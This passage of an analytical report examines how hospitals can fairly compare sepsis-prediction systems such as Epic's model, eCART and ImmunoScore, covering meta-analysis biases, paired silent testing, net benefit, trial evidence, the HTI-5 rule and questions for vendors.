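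Yadgarov and colleagues state that their method overcame the high heterogeneity of earlier meta-analyses. They report a between-study τ² of 0.095 and call it insignificant because it is below 0.1, the smallest difference in AUC that they considered important. But τ² is a variance, and its square root, 0.31, which can be compared with a difference in AUC, is about three times that threshold. Even if 0.095 is actually the standard deviation, variation of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two algorithms whose AUCs differ by a few hundredths.

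When a study tested several models of the same type, the meta-analyses used only the one with the highest AUC, which biases their results upward. If five versions of an algorithm all have a true AUC of 0.80 and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measured AUC will average about 0.82. The bias is smaller when all the versions are tested on the same patients, because their errors are then similar, but it still favors whichever type of model researchers tuned most.

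Other meta-analyses do not support a stable ranking of algorithms either. Fleuren and colleagues thought neural networks had an advantage over decision trees, but Yadgarov and colleagues found none. In Zhang and colleagues' simpler analyses, several types of algorithm were associated with a higher AUC, but none of those associations was statistically clear once the analysis accounted for sample size and how researchers had prepared the data.

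The finding that machine learning outperforms older scores has better support. Yadgarov and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.83 for machine learning, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for scores such as qSOFA and NEWS. Machine learning also did better when both were tested on the same patients. They still rated the evidence as low in certainty. The comparison somewhat favors the newer models because researchers can fit them to local records, while the older scores stay fixed. Doctors also designed several of the older scores to measure how ill a patient is rather than to predict sepsis.

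Even a sound ranking of algorithms could not be used to rank products. Epic's version 2 uses decision trees and Sepsis Watch uses a neural network, but they also differ in their inputs, their training records and the definition of sepsis used to train them.

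## How systems can be compared fairly

A hospital can avoid most of the problems with published AUCs by running the systems it is considering on the same patients. The case mix, the rate of sepsis and the lengths of stay are then identical for every system. Wong and colleagues did this for the two versions of Epic's model, but no published study appears to have compared two vendors' sepsis models this way.

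### Rules for a paired comparison

Evaluators should settle these choices before they see any results, and apply them to every system.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Patients | All adult visits over the same months, with the same exclusions |
| Sepsis and time zero | One main definition, with the results repeated under at least one other |
| Scores that count | Those before time zero and, separately, those before the first culture, lactate or antibiotic order |
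| Horizon and counting | The same horizon, and the same choice between one score per visit and every score |
| Missing scores | A patient with no score counts as not flagged |
| Local training | Every vendor gets the same past records, and the test uses later ones |
| Alert thresholds | Set on the earlier records to reach the same sensitivity, then left alone |
| Visibility | Staff see no alerts from any of the systems |

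The rule on missing scores prevents a system's results from improving because it failed to score difficult patients. If evaluators excluded every patient whom Epic's model could not score in the first hour, they would also exclude any early cases among them that a competing system had detected.

A fair comparison needs a second definition of sepsis because a model trained on Sepsis-3 may have an advantage when Sepsis-3 is the standard. Physicians should also review a sample of records, including some from patients no system flagged, to look for sepsis that nobody treated.

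The rule on visibility is the hardest to follow in hospitals that already rely on alerts, as those in Wong and colleagues' study did. These hospitals should at least state which system's alerts staff could see.

To compare a monitor with a single test such as ImmunoScore, evaluators could select patients with a blood-culture order and use the monitor's latest score when the ImmunoScore result arrives. This would show which product is better at sorting patients already under suspicion, but not how many unsuspected cases the monitor finds.

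Using the same patients also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose one system's AUC is 0.02 higher than another's, and each AUC has a standard error of 0.01. If the systems were tested on different patients, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.014, and the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.01 to 0.05. On the same patients, a sample with unusually difficult cases lowers both AUCs, so much of the error cancels out. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is

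√(0.01² + 0.01² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.006,

and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.03.

Evaluators can estimate how much the difference in AUC varies by chance without knowing the correlation in advance. They draw patients at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, keep each patient's scores from both systems together, and calculate the difference. They then repeat this a thousand times and measure how much the results vary.

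### Six warning scores at Yale

The best existing template for such a test is a study of general deterioration rather than sepsis. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays that included time on a medical or surgical ward, at seven Yale New Haven Health hospitals between March 2019 and November 2023. Three of the scores are proprietary (eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index) and three are public (NEWS, NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score, or MEWS).

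A score counted as correct if the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care within 24 hours. Epic's index updated more often than the others, so the team matched each Epic score with the latest value of the other five. To calculate the AUCs, they picked one random moment from each stay so that longer stays would not count more, and repeated this 100 times.

A NEWS score of 5, a standard alert threshold, caught about half of the deteriorations when each score counted separately. To compare false alarms fairly, the team set the other scores' thresholds to come as close to that sensitivity as possible. In the last three columns, each stay counts once.

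| Score | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 73,761 | 84% | 19% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 107,208 | 82% | 13% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 115,301 | 84% | 12% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 76,287 | 71% | 15% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 121,471 | 82% | 11% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 131,572 | 83% | 10% |

Across the seven hospitals, eCART would have flagged about 43 new patients a day, compared with 68 for NEWS and 71 for Epic's index. Compared with NEWS, eCART would have saved staff a great deal of work while missing only 66 more deteriorations in more than four and a half years.

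Even in a paired test, the result can depend on whether scores or stays are counted. When the thresholds of the Rothman Index and NEWS were matched by counting each score separately, the Rothman Index caught 71% of deteriorations per stay and NEWS caught 84%. Evaluators should match thresholds using whichever unit the hospital will use to judge its alerts.

Lead times also depend on how a study counts missed cases. Edelson and colleagues counted each missed deterioration as zero hours of warning. At a stricter threshold, the median lead time was 11 hours for eCART, eight for NEWS, one for Epic's index and zero for the Rothman Index. The Rothman Index caught fewer than half of the deteriorations at that threshold, so its median had to be zero, however early its correct alerts came. This is a reasonable way to penalize missed cases, but it produces shorter lead times than counting only correctly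 flagged patients.

The scores were much easier to rank within each hospital than across hospitals. eCART's AUC ranged from 0.866 to 0.931 and that of NEWS from 0.784 to 0.870, so NEWS had a slightly higher AUC at its best hospital than eCART had at its worst. But eCART's AUC was higher at every hospital, by 0.054 to 0.085.

A sepsis comparison should avoid the study's weaknesses. Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART that pays royalties, and Edelson works for and partly owns the company AgileMD. The team calculated eCART from past records, while Epic's index and the Rothman Index ran live, with the delays and gaps that involves. Clinicians could see the two live scores, which may have influenced who went to intensive care. The results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which makes it less likely that the alerts had a large effect.

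Even paired tests can give different results if they define the outcome differently. Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier studies of Epic's index that defined deterioration in different ways, and in two of them the index appeared to do better than NEWS.

### Same-patient comparisons for sepsis

Most published comparisons for sepsis involve public scores. *Comparison of early warning scores for sepsis early identification and prediction* (Yu, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2021) tested several of these scores on ward patients at one large academic hospital, using the Sepsis-3 definition. NEWS2 had the highest AUC (0.80) and AUPRC (0.13).

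At the usual thresholds, however, qSOFA had the highest PPV, at 18%. Those thresholds were not matched, so the higher PPV does not make qSOFA the better score. NEWS2 caught 76% of cases, while the published figures imply that qSOFA caught only about 33%. A stricter threshold for NEWS2 would have raised its PPV.

Researchers tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model against SIRS, qSOFA and SOFA on 60,507 admissions to five hospitals in one US health system in 2019 and 2020. Their definition of sepsis resembled ASE, and 2.7% of admissions met it. At a threshold of 8, Epic's model had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 0.79.

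Epic's model was the most accurate of the four but one of the two slowest. Its score typically reached 8 only 68 minutes after time zero, compared with 7 minutes for SIRS and 28 for SOFA. The comparison also slightly favored Epic's model, because the researchers chose 8 after seeing the results, as the most accurate threshold in Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. SOFA caught 97% of cases, but it had a different advantage, because the definition of sepsis required organ dysfunction, which SOFA measures.

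A later study in two county emergency departments found no significant difference between version 1's alerts and alerts based on SIRS. That does not prove the two are equally good. Proving that would require a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters.

Cleveland Clinic (2025) compared its older rule-based alerts with Bayesian Health's software at Fairview Hospital. It reported that the new software produced a tenth as many false alerts, identified 46% more cases, and alerted staff before antibiotics were given in seven times as many cases. These are the right things to measure, but the announcement gives only ratios, so the sevenfold rise could be from 1% of cases to 7% or from 10% to 70%. Cleveland Clinic has also invested in Bayesian Health.

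Any test of two vendors' products should include a free score such as NEWS. Edelson and colleagues recommend NEWS as a standard comparator because it is public, performs well and has established thresholds. A product that cannot outperform NEWS on a hospital's own patients is hard to justify buying.

### When the lower AUC is the better buy

Suppose a hospital tests two systems on the same 10,000 visits over 100 days, and 300 of the patients have sepsis. Each system sorts patients into four risk levels.

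| Risk level | System A, sepsis | System A, no sepsis | System B, sepsis | System B, no sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 180 | 970 | 180 | 388 |
| High | 60 | 485 | 60 | 2,522 |
| Medium | 54 | 1,455 | 36 | 2,910 |
| Low | 6 | 6,790 | 24 | 3,880 |

Counting pairs of patients, and treating those at the same level as ties, gives an AUC of 0.89 for system A and 0.84 for system B. System A's advantage comes mostly from the lower levels, where it is much better at identifying patients who do not have sepsis. That advantage does not help if the hospital alerts only on very high scores.

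| | A, very high only | B, very high only | A, high and above | B, high and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Alerts per day | 11.5 | 5.7 | 17.0 | 31.5 |
| PPV | 16% | 32% | 14% | 8% |

System B needs half as many alerts as system A at 60% sensitivity but about twice as many at 80%. The hospital therefore has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch another case.

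Net benefit puts that decision into the calculation. If *p* is the lowest risk of sepsis at which checking a patient is worthwhile, then

net benefit = [true alerts − false alerts × *p* / (1 − *p*)] / number of patients.

A hospital willing to check up to ten patients to find one case has a *p* of 10%, so nine false alarms cancel out one true alert. For system B at the very high level, the net benefit per 10,000 patients is 180 − 388/9 = 137. System A's net benefit is 72 at that level and 78 at the high level and above, so system B is the better choice for this hospital despite its lower AUC.

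A hospital willing to check 50 patients to find one case of sepsis has a *p* of 2%. When both systems alert on high scores and above, system A now has a net benefit of 210 and system B has one of 181, so this hospital should buy system A.

Watson and colleagues used net benefit to compare ImmunoScore with older tests. At a threshold probability of 20%, using ImmunoScore instead of procalcitonin was equivalent to finding 3.6 more cases per 100 patients without adding unnecessary interventions. The result applies only to patients who had a blood culture ordered.

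Net benefit gives equal weight to an alert ten hours before treatment and one ten minutes after it. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of all sepsis cases that each system flagged before the first antibiotic order, and how long before. The share should be of all cases because a system that catches few patients can still have a long median lead time in those it catches.

Calibration needs a separate check if doctors will read the score as a risk. ImmunoScore's average calibration error was 3.8 percentage points in Watson and colleagues' study. That is smaller than the error of Epic's version 2 at Mass General Brigham, even before allowing for the much lower sepsis rate there.

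### Accuracy and benefit

Even the most accurate system may not help patients. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven randomized trials of sepsis alerts of any kind, with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients received antibiotics an average of five minutes sooner and stayed in the hospital about a quarter of a day less, but either difference could be due to chance.

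They conclude that the evidence is insufficient to recommend screening for sepsis, although the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends it. But the trials were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 15% to 13% would require about 4,700 sepsis patients in each arm, almost three times as many as all seven trials had altogether.

*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies with 19,580 patients, in which mortality was 19% lower with alerts (confidence interval 9% to 29% lower). The effect is close in size to that in the randomized trials, and the estimate is more precise. But most of the 22 studies were probably not randomized, since Ein Alshaeba and colleagues found only seven randomized trials in any part of the hospital. Other changes in care could therefore explain some of the difference.

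An alert's effect on treatment time depends partly on how quickly the hospital already treats patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, gives results for two randomized studies. In MetroHealth's trial of 598 patients, Epic's alert and a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai hospital, a model with an AUC of 0.93 cut the median from 50 minutes to 46. The Thai staff were already treating most patients within an hour, so even an accurate alert could save little time.

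An alert also helps only if staff respond to it. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). Clinician adoption of Bayesian Health's software was 89% in earlier research, according to Cleveland Clinic's announcement. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but response rates that far apart would outweigh most differences in accuracy. For example, staff who respond to 13% of alerts from a system that catches 80% of cases would act on about 10% of cases, while staff who respond to 89% of alerts from a system that catches 60% would act on about 53%.

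The article attributes much of TREWS's success to the nurses and doctors who helped design it, but says no single cause explains the contrast with Epic's model. A hospital can test this by comparing response rates in a short live trial after the silent one.

### Licenses, costs and access to data

A paired test requires access to both products, and a hospital normally licenses only one. Including ImmunoScore adds laboratory costs, because every patient in the test needs procalcitonin and C-reactive protein results. Prenosis measured these in leftover blood samples, which most hospitals do not store.

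Smaller hospitals also have too few sepsis cases for a precise estimate. With 100 sepsis patients, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Reducing the margin to three points takes around 1,000 patients. Hospitals can pool results without sharing patients' records, as Wong and colleagues did by analyzing the data separately at each health system under a common protocol.

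Federal rules have given hospitals some help getting information from vendors, but that help is ending. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it, including sepsis alerts. These include the tool's intended patients, its training data, how its developers validated it and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

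On October 26, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalized HTI-5, a rule that eliminates these "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria; ONC had proposed removing 34. It takes effect on December 27, 2026, 60 days after publication, except for some provisions that start on January 1, 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

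When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The model cards let a hospital find out which patients and definitions a vendor had used to calculate its AUC. However, vendors had to provide them only to users, not to the public, and a description of each vendor's own test does not make two AUCs comparable. Once the requirement ends, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it, preferably before signing a contract.

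### Questions for a vendor

- Will you let us run your system silently beside a competitor's on our own patients, and publish the results?
- Which patients were in the test behind your AUC, and what was the AUC among admitted patients alone?
- How did you define sepsis and time zero, and what happens to the AUC under another definition?
- Did you count each visit once or every score, and what was the prediction horizon?
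- What share of sepsis cases did you exclude, including patients who had no usable score before time zero?
- Do any of the inputs reflect what clinicians have already ordered or given?
- At the threshold you recommend, how many alerts should we expect per day, and how many will be correct?
- What share of all sepsis cases does the system flag before the first antibiotic order, and how long before?
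- What is the worst result that any hospital has had with this version?
- How many past records do you need to train the system here, and who will check and pay for retraining if its accuracy slips?
- Has a randomized trial compared patients whose clinicians saw the alerts with patients whose clinicians did not?
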